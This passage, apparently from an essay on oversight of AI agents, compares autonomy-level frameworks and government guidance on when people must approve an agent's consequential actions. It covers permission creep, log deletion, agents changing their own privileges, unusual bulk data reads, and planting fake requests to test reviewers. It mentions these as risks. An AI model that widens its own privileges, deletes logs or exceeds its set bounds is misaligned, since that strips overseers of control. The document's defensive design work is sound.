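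Their argument that requests are often ambiguous has held up better, as Yang and colleagues' tests of unstated limits showed. In the table, a person therefore reviews actions where missing an unstated wish could do serious harm, such as deleting customer data. The automated reviewer handles dependencies because most of what matters about a package, such as whether its name imitates a well-known one, doesn't depend on the user's unstated wishes.

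Wang and colleagues also found that in most products, each click on "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and that only two products supported narrowing it again. A team that starts with this table could find, a year later, that exceptions to it cover nearly everything the agent does. If each permission expired after perhaps a month, someone would have to decide whether to renew it.

### Classifying the user's role

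Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five roles for the user:

1. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time.
3. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads.
4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs credentials or wants to do something consequential.
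5. An observer can read the agent's logs and use an emergency off-switch, but nothing else.

The fourth role is only partly management by consent, because the agent asks about a few actions and takes the rest alone. Feng and colleagues recommend it for tasks with many low-stakes decisions for this reason, but they leave open how the agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential. The agent shouldn't have to make that judgment, because people have already made it in the table.

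They mainly argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability, since even a very capable agent can ask before every step. This usefully corrects the habit of loosening the rules whenever a better model arrives, although a better model may lower p and so justify some loosening.

A role describes the whole relationship between user and agent, but the engineer may be an observer for sandboxed tests and an approver for migrations in the same hour. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and they accept that a new tool, such as one that can change a database, would require a new certificate. This nearly concedes that the right level depends on the actions available. Wu and colleagues tried the roles in a pilot survey, but participants found them difficult and slow to interpret, so the final survey used a simple scale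 from close supervision to independent work.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to the table by separating permission to take part in an action from how independently the action may proceed. At level A2, an agent needs human approval or an equivalent outside confirmation before it carries out a consequential action. At A3, it may act alone within set bounds. The engineer's agent could have permission for both a rollback and a migration, with A3 for the rollback and A2 for the migration.

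### What governments recommend

Official guidance documents agree that people should control high-impact and irreversible actions, but differ on whether people must approve them first. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want prior human approval for high-impact actions. They would also hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, and bar agents from changing their own privileges. The Australian Government's standard for its own agencies allows either a human "in the loop" or a human "on the loop", which correspond roughly to consent and exception. It lists human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions but doesn't specify that the intervention must come before the action. An agent that announces a bulk email and sends it five minutes later unless somebody objects might satisfy the government standard but not the Directorate's guidance.

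The table mostly follows the stricter guidance, with two exceptions. The six agencies list system resets among the actions that need human review or approval, but the table lets an agent restart a failing server within fixed limits, because waiting can do more harm than an unnecessary restart. The agencies also list network egress, meaning any data leaving the company's network. If that covers every web request, an agent that looks up documentation 30 times a day would generate 30 prompts, and the engineer would soon approve them without reading them. A list of permitted websites would protect her better than those prompts.

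The agencies probably don't intend the strictest reading. They want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when approval is necessary, so a team could decide in advance that restarting one server is not high-impact. For moderate stakes, they suggest approval by several agents, adding a person when the stakes are high. This resembles the table's use of automated review, though similar models may make the same mistake. But the agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Following this literally would rule out most of the actions in the table's last six rows. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a more gradual approach, in which organisations start with lower-risk uses before expanding agents' autonomy. It still includes human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions.

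IMDA is more explicit about the limits of human attention. It considers continuous oversight of every workflow impractical at scale and asks for checkpoints at four kinds of action: high-stakes, irreversible, unusual for that agent, or chosen by the user. Unusual actions have no row in the table because what counts as unusual depends on the agent's history. An agent that normally reads ten customer records and then requests 10,000 should stop, even though each read is permitted. A limit on the number of records per session would catch this without a model having to judge what is normal.

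IMDA also recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since few rejections or fast answers may mean they are approving by reflex. But a high approval rate is ambiguous, so the team could also measure how often reviewers catch harmful requests by occasionally planting a fake one, as Anthropic did with its testers. If the engineer approves most of the planted deletions, the team should work on snapshots and narrower credentials before adding another class of action to her list.
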